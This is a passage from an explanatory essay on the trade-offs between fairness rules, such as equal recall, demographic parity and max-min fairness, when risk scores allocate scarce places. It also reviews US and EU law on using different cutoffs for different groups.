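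Rodolfa and colleagues found almost no downside to separate cutoffs in real programmes. They tested equal recall on the lists for Johnson County, San José and El Salvador, and on a fourth problem that they set up with public data. The fourth problem was to choose 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded on DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for American teachers. They compared white and non-white people in Johnson County, homes in richer and poorer areas of San José, students in El Salvador who were or weren't well above the usual age for their grade, and schools with more and less poverty on DonorsChoose.

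The researchers tested the adjustment the way a programme would use a model. They trained many models on one period, used the next period to choose a model and divide the places between groups, and measured the results on the period after that. They repeated this over 5 to 10 periods, depending on the programme. Before any adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme, and the differences were far from statistically significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84).

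With so few periods, a test like this would miss a small loss, so the p-values don't show that there is none. The one-point limit is more informative. It amounts to at most 5 people on Johnson County's list of 500 and at most 100 students on El Salvador's list of 10,000. A ministry might well accept a loss of that size, though it isn't trivial, to close such a large gap.

Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing the best model separately for each group. This did no better than adjusting one model, and it did worse for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Johnson County data, too few to reliably identify the best model for them.

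The two sets of results are more similar than they first appear. Rodolfa and colleagues tested only equal recall. Under that rule, Goethals and colleagues also found an average loss below one percentage point on five of the six datasets. The large losses in their table come from demographic parity.

They do disagree about tight budgets. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that separate cutoffs lose few true cases when places are scarce, because a high cutoff has plenty of true cases just above and below it, so a small shift in each group's cutoff can close the gap. Goethals and colleagues found such a small loss only where the base rate was much higher than the share selected and the model was good enough. Both groups then have more near-certain cases than there are places, so swapping one for another loses very few true cases.

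The public programmes appear to fit that condition. El Salvador could help about 10,000 of 300,000 students, or 3%, when about 25% would drop out. In San José the test list covered 500 of roughly 4,500 properties, and 43% had violations. Rodolfa and colleagues add the condition that the model must work about as well for each group. They expect larger losses where it doesn't, and the noise experiment on the Adult data supports this.

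### A fixed detention rate in Broward County

The losses from separate cutoffs look larger in an earlier study of bail. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and fixed the share detained at 30%, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They compared the safest possible detention list with the safest list that met each of three fairness rules.

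| Fairness rule | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the safest list would release |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of each race detained | 9% | 17% |
| Same false positive rate for each race | 7% | 14% |
| Same share detained among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

They prove that, if risk varies continuously, the safest way to meet either of the first two rules at a fixed detention rate is to use a separate cutoff for each race. Within a race, releasing a riskier person while detaining a less risky one never improves safety. The third rule needs a separate cutoff for each combination of race and conviction history.

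These percentages are not comparable with losses of precision. The 9% is a rise in missed cases, and equal recall in the 1,000-person example raises missed cases by 2.6% (3.6 extra misses on top of 136). The two cases still differ in scale. If 17% of detainees change and 30% of defendants are detainees, about 5% of all defendants swap places, compared with 1.8% of people in the example. An authority that detains three people in ten also has to go beyond the most obvious cases, and the people it swaps can differ a good deal in risk.

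The safest list detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Separate cutoffs would remove the second gap, but only by releasing some Black defendants and detaining an equal number of lower-risk white defendants in their place.

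## Which idea of equity fits a resource that is scarce?

Rules for dividing places between groups differ most when an institution knows far more about one group than the other. In the information-gap example, each group of 500 has 100 high-risk people. In the well-recorded group, 100 people score 0.8, while everyone in the poorly recorded group scores 0.2.

| Rule for the 100 places | Places for well recorded and poorly recorded | Found in each | Recall in each | Found in total |
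|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | 0.80 and 0 | 80 |
| Equal recall | 20 and 80 | 16 and 16 | 0.16 and 0.16 | 32 |
| Demographic parity | 50 and 50 | 40 and 10 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 50 |

On average, every 10 places reach 8 cases in the well-recorded group and 2 in the poorly recorded group, so equal recall takes four times as many places in the poorly recorded group. Most of the budget then goes to people picked by lottery from that group, because the institution cannot distinguish its higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones.

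Whatever the split, finding one more case in the poorly recorded group means finding four fewer in the other. An institution should therefore give the poorly recorded group every place if it values a case there more than four times as much as a case in the other group, and no places if it values it less than four times as much. With fixed weights, a 50–50 split is never better than every other split. To justify an even split, the institution has to care about the shares themselves, or think that an extra case matters less in a group it already serves well.

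### How equal recall can lose nearly every case

Max-min fairness makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Goethals and colleagues applied it to measures such as the miss rate. Bachmat and Livni Navon compare it with equal opportunity, and measure how well off a group is by the number of cases found per member. If every group could still gain from extra places and the budget covers less than half the population, max-min fairness makes the number of cases found per member the same in every group.

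Equal opportunity instead requires finding the same share of each group's cases. The two rules give the same result if the groups have equal base rates, as in the information-gap example. If base rates differ, equal opportunity gives more places to the group with the higher rate. In the 1,000-person example, it gives group A 62 of the 120 places. Max-min fairness gives A 52, which finds 37.2 cases in each group. Recall is then 0.305 in A and 0.396 in B, which reverses the original gap.

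They also prove that max-min fairness gives at least as many places per member to the group whose scores have the thinner upper tail. When base rates are equal, equal opportunity does the same, so it is stricter than demographic parity. Goethals and colleagues found that equal opportunity reduced performance less than demographic parity did, but most of their datasets had large differences in base rates.

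The loss has no upper limit. Suppose a place finds p cases in the well-recorded group and q in the other, the base rates are equal and there are K places. Equal recall gives the well-recorded group K × q/(p + q) places and finds 2pqK/(p + q) cases in total. The highest scores find pK, which is larger by a factor of

(p + q) / 2q

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the factor is 2.5. If each group instead has 10,000 members but still only 100 high-risk people, everyone in the poorly recorded group scores 0.01. Equal recall then gives that group about 99 of the 100 places and finds about two cases in total, while choosing the people with the highest scores still finds 80.

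Bachmat and Livni Navon simulated a less extreme case, with places for 1% of people and equal base rates, in which one group's scores had ten times the variance of the other's. About 23 in 10,000 people were high-risk. (The paper gives 23 per 1,000, but its own rates are consistent only with 23 per 10,000.) Selecting the people with the highest scores found 1.6 of the 23, and selecting by max-min fairness found 1.1, about 30% fewer. With places for 15% of people and a different pair of score distributions, max-min fairness found about 8% fewer.

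### Rules that guarantee a minimum

Two of the rules that Bachmat and Livni Navon propose cannot lose so much. One is their version of proportional fairness, which maximises

(A's share of the population) × log(cases found per member of A) + (B's share) × log(cases found per member of B)

When the groups are the same size, this amounts to maximising the product of the two groups' counts. In the information-gap example, the product is 80 × 0 = 0 when places go to the highest scores, 16 × 16 = 256 under equal recall and 40 × 10 = 400 under a 50–50 split, which is the highest possible. The logarithm values percentage changes, and at 50–50 one more place would raise either group's count by 2%, so moving a place from one group to the other brings no gain.

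They prove that, for two groups of equal size, proportional fairness finds at least half as many cases as giving every place to the highest scorers. Let W be the group that the highest scores favour, and suppose the other group, V, gets n places under proportional fairness. The last place given to each group finds t cases in W and u cases in V. Every place in V finds at least u cases, so V's count is at least n × u. The last place adds the same percentage to each group's count, so W's count is at least n × t. Moving all n places to W would add at most n × t cases, because W's highest scorers already have places. That is no more than W's existing count, so the total could at most double.

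The proof assumes calibrated scores, and any calibration error lowers the guarantee by the same amount. In the information-gap example, the guarantee is 40 cases (half the best count), or 4% of the population, so scores that are off by two percentage points on average would cut it to 20 cases. For a rare outcome, a tiny error could remove the guarantee. The guarantee also weakens when the groups differ in size, because the guaranteed fraction of the best count is then the favoured group's share of the population instead of half. If the well-recorded group were a tenth of the population, proportional fairness might find only a tenth as many cases as selecting the people with the highest scores.

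Demographic parity gives the same guarantee of a half when two groups are equal in size. Each group's highest scorers fill half of the places, and the top half of any ranked list contains at least half of its expected cases. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer proportional fairness to parity. Unlike parity, though, proportional fairness takes account of how many cases each group's places find.

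The other proposal is achievable equal opportunity. For each group, the institution works out how many cases it would find if that group got the whole budget. It then divides the places so that it finds the same fraction of that number in every group. Supporters argue that the budget could never reach high-risk people beyond that number, so they should not affect the division. If one group got all 100 places, the institution could find 80 cases in the well-recorded group or 20 in the other. A 50–50 split finds half of each, which is 40 and 10.

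Suppose a rule must find the same fraction of achievable cases in each of m groups, where a group's achievable cases are those the institution could find by spending the whole budget on that group. The institution could draw up a separate list for each group as if that group had the whole budget, then give each person on every list a place with probability 1/m. This lottery uses the budget exactly and meets the requirement. Together the lists contain at least as many cases as the best single list, so the lottery finds at least 1/m of that number, and the best rule that meets the requirement does no worse. Bachmat and Livni Navon give an example that comes arbitrarily close to this limit, so with ten groups the rule might lose almost 90% of the cases that the best single list would find.

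Both guarantees assume that each person belongs to only one group, that every case counts the same, that the institution can use lotteries, and that it fills every place.

The table applies the rules to the 1,000-person example, where the score works about equally well in both groups.

| Rule for the 120 places | Places for A and B | Found in A and B | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 80 and 40 | 54.0 and 26.0 | 80.0 |
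| Proportional fairness | 67.5 and 52.5 | 46.5 and 31.0 | 77.5 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 62 and 58 | 43.2 and 33.2 | 76.4 |
| Equal opportunity | 62 and 58 | 43.2 and 33.2 | 76.4 |
| Demographic parity | 60 and 60 | 42.0 and 34.0 | 76.0 |
| Max-min fairness | 52 and 68 | 37.2 and 37.2 | 74.4 |

The strictest rule loses 5.6 of 80 cases here but 48 of 80 in the information-gap example, so an institution should find out why recall differs before debating which rule to adopt.

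Achievable equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it bases each group's claim on what the institution can currently predict. A group with worse records therefore has a smaller claim. In the information-gap example, a high-risk person in the poorly recorded group has a 10% chance of a place, compared with 40% in the other group, yet this counts as equal under the rule.

### Policies that nobody would choose

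In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to starting from a fairness rule. They simulate a college with a million applicants and seats for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wants to admit students who are likely to graduate and to increase the number from a disadvantaged group. Its members disagree about how much of one goal to give up for the other. But if policy X does better than policy Y on both goals with the same number of seats, no member should choose Y, however they weigh the two goals. In economists' terms, X Pareto dominates Y.

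The simulation tested five definitions of fairness, all of which refer to what would have happened under a different decision or to a person of a different race. Every policy that met any of the five was dominated. The most extreme definition was counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if the applicant's race had been different, along with any schooling and test scores that race affected. Under fairly mild conditions, the only way to meet it is to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

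In this example, an undominated policy always selects the highest scorers within each group, so two groups need two cutoffs. Once the institution has chosen one cutoff, the budget determines the other, which leaves one free choice. Equalized odds imposes two conditions, and one free choice can almost never satisfy both. To meet them, the institution almost always has to pass over some people in favour of lower scorers from the same group.

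In the 1,000-person example, 120 interventions reach 42.0 cases in group A and 32.4 in group B under equalized odds, compared with 43.2 and 33.2 under equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is therefore better for high-risk people in both groups, and it leads to fewer needless interventions overall. Only somebody who values equal false positive rates for their own sake would choose equalized odds here.

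The proof does not cover demographic parity or equal recall. Each imposes only one condition, which a pair of cutoffs can satisfy, so the result need not be dominated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this for parity and for equal false positive rates. In the information-gap example, all three ways of dividing the places pass the test because each selects the highest scorers in each group and fills the budget.

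They argue that matching a rate across groups, as these simpler rules do, is a poor proxy for whatever the institution hopes to achieve. Their data mirror the records of about 50,000 patients at an academic hospital, which can enrol 2% of them in a programme for people with complex needs. A model predicts which patients will be among the most expensive 10%.

| Rule for about 1,000 places | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
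|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 758 | 205 |
| Equal miss rates for Black and White patients | 747 | 113 |

Black patients in these data were more likely to have high costs, so the ordinary list included a larger share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost White patients. Equalising the miss rates therefore meant raising the threshold for Black patients. A hospital that adopted the rule to direct more care to Black patients would have cut their places by 45%. Among women aged 25 to 34, where Black patients had lower costs, the rule had the opposite effect.

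Black patients were considerably more likely than White patients with the same predicted cost to have at least five chronic conditions, so a model that misses high-cost patients at equal rates in both groups can still miss patients in need at unequal rates. A supporter of equal recall could argue that the rule worked as intended, because high-cost White patients had been less likely than high-cost Black patients to get a place. That argument would be stronger if the model predicted illness instead of cost.

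### Asking people what they would give up

If no formula can settle the division, the institution needs to know how much of one goal people would trade for another. *Learning to be Fair* (2021), by Chohlas-Wood and co-authors, proposes asking them and then computing the best policy from their answers. Its motivating example is a programme that offers people rides to court so they do not miss hearings. Rides cost more for people who live farther away, and average spending per person is capped. The policy is meant to maximise a utility that includes the direct social value of each decision and people's preferences about how spending is divided among groups.

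The calculation can be written as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100 people due in court, and the budget is $1,000. A ride costs $10 from the near neighbourhood and $25 from the far one, and each ride raises the passenger's chance of appearing by 20 percentage points.

| Policy | Rides from near and far | Spending on near and far | Extra appearances |
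|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 100 and 0 | $1,000 and $0 | 20 |
| Equal spending | 50 and 20 | $500 and $500 | 14 |
| Equal rides | 28.6 and 28.6 | $286 and $714 | 11.4 |

The unknowns are the number of rides for each neighbourhood. The program maximises

extra appearances − λ × (gap in spending, in hundreds of dollars)

where λ (lambda) is the number of appearances that people would give up to narrow the gap by $100. Total spending cannot exceed $1,000, and neither neighbourhood can have more than 100 rides. Moving $100 from near to far takes away ten rides and adds four, which loses 1.2 appearances and narrows the gap by $200. If λ is below 0.6, the best policy spends everything on the near neighbourhood. Above 0.6, it splits the money equally.

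Researchers can estimate λ without mentioning it by asking people to choose between two outcomes, such as 20 extra appearances with all the money going to one neighbourhood, or 14 with an equal split. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite two teams that surveyed a diverse sample of Americans about similar trade-offs in programmes that use algorithms to allocate government benefits.

The same method works for the 1,000-person example, where separate cutoffs find about 0.22 fewer cases for each percentage point of recall gap they close. Anyone willing to give up more cases than that per point should prefer equal recall. With the weights α = β = 1 and γ = 2, Singh and colleagues' loss was lowest with every place empty. With the same weights, a linear program would move 18 places to group B and still find 76 people, because it can set a separate cutoff for each group.

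The example's answer changes abruptly at the break-even value, so survey estimates of 0.21 and 0.23 would produce different lists. With real scores, each further point of the gap requires a larger sacrifice to close as more places move, so the program closes only part of the gap. The result still depends on how precisely people can say what they would trade, and on who answers the survey.

### Why an institution might pay for equality

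Rodolfa and colleagues' case for comparing recall in programmes that provide help has a parallel in Donahue and Kleinberg's *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019), which studies how to divide a resource between regions before anybody knows how many people in each will need it. Donahue and Kleinberg call an allocation fair if people who need the resource have the same chance of getting it wherever they live. On this view, missing records don't weaken a person's claim to the resource.

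They also consider a looser requirement, that the chances differ by no more than α. In the information-gap example, each ten percentage points of permitted gap lets the institution find six more cases. A limit of zero gives the 32 cases found under equal recall, a limit of 30 points gives the 50–50 split, and a limit of 80 points selects by highest score. An institution that would miss too many cases under strict equality can choose an intermediate limit. Donahue and Kleinberg show that the loss can be unbounded if resources come in whole units. With one bed and two regions, equal chances would mean leaving the bed empty unless the institution could draw lots for it.

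The loss of cases under equal recall may be the result of past neglect. If the institution had equally good records on both groups, 100 people in each would score 0.8, and it could split the places equally, find 80 cases and have equal recall without losing any cases. The 48 cases lost to equal recall are therefore a result of the missing records. If the institution is responsible for the gap in records, it seems wrong for the people it failed to record to bear the whole burden. But equal recall moves the burden to 64 high-risk people in the well-recorded group, not to the institution. Those people would otherwise have had places, and they did not cause the gap.

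There are also practical reasons to reserve some places for a group on which the model has little data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a college that has admitted students only from certain high schools has no outcome data for the others, so its predictions for applicants from those schools are likely to be worse and may reinforce its past admissions choices. Similarly, a programme that never serves a group with poor records may never learn who in that group needs help. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also concede that a fair procedure might build trust and so improve later outcomes, although their example is medical decisions that ignore race. Trust could matter here too, since people who expect nothing from a programme have little reason to give it their details.

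*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that allocating scarce resources directly by risk can be highly unfair even when the score itself is fair. An institution can derive a fairer ranking from the scores, but the adjusted numbers no longer estimate risk. It should keep the original scores and change only how it allocates places, because a doctor deciding whether treatment is worthwhile still needs the original risk estimates.

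When a gap comes mainly from base rates, equal recall reduces efficiency only slightly in these examples, and an institution that provides help can reasonably adopt it. When a gap comes from missing information, an equal split is easier to defend while the institution improves its records, because the split finds 18 more people than equal recall and gives every group a real chance of places. This judgement puts some value on the shares themselves, and others may disagree with it.

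Even in the 2018 version of their argument, which favoured one threshold for everybody as a starting point, Corbett-Davies and colleagues allowed that policymakers with limited resources might put certain groups first. The later version compares designing an algorithm to designing public policy, and suggests adapting the democratic methods that legislators use. This would take the choice of weights away from the people who build the model, but a small group could still be outvoted, so a general survey could repeat the neglect that produced the poor records. A public body could survey the affected groups separately and publish the exchange rate it adopts, for example missing up to four cases in one group to find one more in the other.

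## Is it lawful to set different cutoffs for different groups?

Even if an institution accepts the trade-offs of equal recall, the law may forbid the most direct way to achieve it, which is to set a different cutoff for each group. In the United States, employers cannot set different hiring-test cutoffs by race or sex, and lenders cannot do so with credit scores. Elsewhere the answer depends on the field, the country and the characteristic that defines the groups. The single cutoff that Singh and colleagues call "legally compliant" avoids one kind of discrimination claim but can leave an institution open to another.

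### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

American lawyers call the first kind disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. They call the second disparate impact, which is when a neutral rule burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. If the groups in the 1,000-person example were racial groups, a cutoff of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B would be disparate treatment. A cutoff of 0.6 for both would not be, but it selects 16% of group A and 8% of group B, which could be disparate impact.

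The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in a case about a power company that required job applicants to pass tests. According to the case summary in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Decision*, an employer cannot keep a test that is neutral in form and intent if it "freezes" the effects of earlier discrimination.

Both ideas are now in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the law and publishes its text. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 added a ban on adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end "race norming", in which employers saw scores based on each applicant's rank within their own racial group. An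 employer therefore can't avoid the ban by taking the highest scorers from each group. Read literally, the ban also stops an employer from correcting a score that is too low for one sex, even if the correction would make the score more accurate.

Suppose the 1,000 people are applicants for 120 jobs, and the score estimates each person's chance of doing the job well. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, available in the eCFR, treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. As a rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. With a cutoff of 0.6, group B's rate is half of group A's. To meet the four-fifths rule, the cutoff would have to fall to 0.2, and the employer would have to hire 560 people. Giving 62 jobs to group A and 58 to group B equalizes recall and easily meets the rule, but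 it breaks section 106.

The single cutoff can still be lawful, because Title VII lets the employer show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A score calibrated in both groups is good evidence of this. The applicant can respond by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer's defence therefore rests on how well the score predicts performance, not on using the same cutoff for everyone.

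### Where American enforcement stands

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims since April 2025, when President Trump issued the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority under every statute, arguing that the threat of liability pushes businesses into racial balancing. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect differs from one law to another.

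| Field | What changed | Who can still argue disparate impact under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | Federal agencies dropped the theory | Applicants and employees, in court |
| Mortgages and housing (Fair Housing Act) | The order gave enforcement low priority | Private plaintiffs, in court |
| Other lending (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | A new rule excluded it from 21 July 2026 | Plaintiffs who persuade a court to reject the rule |
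| Programmes with federal funding (Title VI) | Several departments repealed their rules | Nobody, under the repealed rules |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, color and national origin in any program that receives federal money, including most hospitals and schools. The Justice Department's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) ended disparate-impact liability under that department's rules on 10 December 2025. The Department of Transportation later issued a similar rule. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's version. These repeals matter more than the change in employment law because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private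 individuals could not sue under Title VI's disparate-impact rules, which left only the agencies to enforce them.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* still bars lenders from considering race or sex, but no longer recognises claims based on effects alone. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau also closed an exception that had let lenders use race or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

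The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn the rule, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The two sides will finish filing their arguments on 12 January 2027. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026), and state laws are unchanged.

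For employers, the largest change came in June 2026 with *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for effects without regard to likely intent. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. The employer in the hiring example would win easily under that standard.

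However, the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. Rejected applicants can still sue under the statute, and judges can still ask for proof of business necessity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Former EEOC leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The commission has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

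States may take over some of the enforcement. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (National Fair Housing Alliance [NFHA], 2026). The executive order asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, so courts may also have to decide that question.

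A single cutoff is safer under federal law than it was two years ago, particularly for schools and hospitals. But this is due to enforcement policy, which could change with the next administration.

### Public bodies and the Constitution

A county, public hospital or court must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal results alone do not violate it, so a public body that uses one cutoff is unlikely to violate it unless it chose that cutoff to disadvantage a group. If a public body sets a cutoff for each race, it is deliberately classifying people by race, and courts apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Title VI applies the same standard to private organisations that take federal money, including private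 hospitals.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down admissions systems that considered race in filling a limited number of places, but the majority accepted that remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law could be a compelling interest. To defend separate cutoffs on this ground, a county would probably have to prove that it had discriminated unlawfully. Missing records on one group, as in the information-gap example, would not be enough.

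*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do once it has seen a gap in results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, found that the results would leave Black candidates out of the promotions, and threw the results away for fear of a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court held that, under Title VII, an employer may discard results for this reason only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It also noted that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. An institution therefore takes less legal risk by examining group results on past data than by changing a cutoff after seeing who has made the list.

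In health care, a 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also made providers responsible for discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include risk scores. From May 2025, providers had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That duty would not cover the diabetes model that leaves out race and so underestimates risk for Asian Americans, but the regulation's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

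Courts have not settled whether a public body can use race to ration medical care. In December 2021, New York State issued priorities for scarce COVID-19 treatments that counted being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor. Federal courts dismissed the challenges because the plaintiffs had not shown that the policy harmed them, so they did not rule on whether the policy was lawful.

### Age, sex and residence

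The rules for other characteristics are often looser. Section 106 does not cover age. A separate law protects workers aged 40 and over, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that it does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. Under Regulation B, a lender can use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones. It can also use a different scorecard for applicants in their twenties and favour applicants aged 62 or over.

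Public bodies have somewhat more room to classify people by sex than by race, because a classification by sex only has to be substantially related to an important objective. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS reoffending score even though it took account of sex, partly because doing so made the score more accurate. The court ruled on due process, not equal protection, so the case only indirectly supports separate cutoffs.

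Cutoffs that differ by place of residence usually need only a rational justification. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, used to admit students by examination. In 2020 its school board began reserving places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each local middle school, which is close to having a separate cutoff for each school. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. However, in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that required a year's residence in a county before a poor patient could get free non-emergency care there, because the law penalised people who had moved from another state.

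Singh and colleagues base their legal argument on section 106 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which cover hiring and lending. Neither law covers decisions about reoffending or hospital readmission, the subjects of two of their three experiments. The hospital experiment compares age groups, and US law has no general ban on using age in medical decisions. Their argument is sound for race and sex in hiring and lending, but it is not a reason for every institution to use one cutoff for all groups.

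### Europe

EU law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A separate cutoff for each ethnic group would be direct discrimination, which the law permits only under narrow exceptions. A single cutoff that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the institution can show that the cutoff is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Unlike the United States, the EU still prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, so a hospital or welfare office that uses a single cutoff has more to justify in Europe.

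EU directives prohibit discrimination based on ethnic origin in employment, social protection, health care, education, and goods and services. They prohibit age discrimination only in employment, where they allow differences of treatment by age that a member state can justify. Many countries' own laws go further.

Positive action is the main exception that might permit separate cutoffs, but the EU's Court of Justice has kept it narrow. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, as long as the employer also considered each candidate's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that put candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. Giving a place to someone in group B who scores 0.4 instead of someone in group A who scores 0.6 looks more like the rejected rule.

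A preference among people with equal scores can still affect who gets many of the places. If the example's institution had only 100 places, it would have 60 left for the 80 people tied at 0.6.

| How the last 60 places go out | Recall in A | Recall in B | Gap | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 80 | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.152 | 68 |
| Group B first, then a lottery in A | 0.344 | 0.277 | 0.068 | 68 |

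The preference more than halves the gap without losing any cases, because everyone in the tie has the same risk. An automatic preference would still fail the *Marschall* test. Both rulings are about sex in employment, so it is uncertain how far they extend to other programmes. In American hiring, breaking ties by race or sex would still be disparate treatment.

Data protection law also creates a practical obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, though not sex or age. An institution without data on ethnicity cannot measure a recall gap between ethnic groups. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic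 or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for most systems, and extending the exception to more organisations, so an institution should check which timetable now applies. Even if extended, the exception would not legalise separate cutoffs, because it allows a provider to use ethnicity to test and repair a system, not to collect it for every new person, as a group-specific cutoff would require.

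### Narrowing a gap without using group membership

Some methods use group data to train a model but ignore group membership when making decisions. Training penalises unequal results, so the model learns to give weight to features that are more common in the disadvantaged group. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) examined this approach in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* If the other features reveal group membership completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce separate cutoffs exactly, so it still treats the groups differently without using group membership directly. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

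Their example is a hiring model that uses work experience and hair length. In the invented data, women have less experience on average and longer hair, so a model trained to hire men and women at equal rates favors long hair. This helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women, although hair has nothing to do with the job.

The same thing can happen in the 1,000-person example. Suppose that 60% of group B and 20% of group A live in one district, and that living there doesn't help predict a person's risk once their score is known. The institution uses a lottery to move 37 places from people outside the district who score 0.6 to people inside it who score 0.4.

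| Way of reaching roughly equal recall | Places moved | Recall in A and B | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | 18 | 0.354 and 0.353 | 76.4 |
| Preference for the district | 37 | 0.337 and 0.335 | 72.6 |

The blind method loses about twice as many cases because many of the places it moves do not go from group A to group B. About nine people in group B who scored 0.6 lose a place, and about ten in group A who scored 0.4 gain one. Lipton and colleagues conclude that openly using group membership gives a better trade-off between accuracy and equal results.

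Using a proxy can still be disparate treatment. Under the revised Regulation B, a neutral criterion is unlawful if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to advantage or disadvantage people with a protected characteristic. A lender that chose the district because of its racial make-up would risk breaking this rule.

An institution can also use group data only for validation. It trains several models without that data, compares their recall in each group on past data, and picks one with a smaller gap among those that find similar numbers of cases. The same model and cutoff then apply to every applicant, and the ranking within each group still reflects predicted risk. This narrows the gap only if such a model exists, and part of the narrowing can come from worse results for the better-served group, as happened when Boddupalli removed income from the LendingClub model.

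### Can race-aware design be lawful?

Lawyers disagree about whether using group data in this way is itself discrimination. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that it often is not. In Kim's view, some ways of taking race into account when building a model, such as checking whether the training data represent Black people properly, do not discriminate against anyone, and only those that do need the special justification that courts require for affirmative action.

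In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang are less confident. They expect courts to treat many fairness methods as racial classifications, and they look for a defence in cases about government contracts, where public bodies could use race to remedy discrimination they were responsible for. Under that defence, the size of a method's adjustment would have to match the documented harm, and a general aim of equal recall would not be enough. Both articles appeared before the Harvard ruling, which made any such defence harder.

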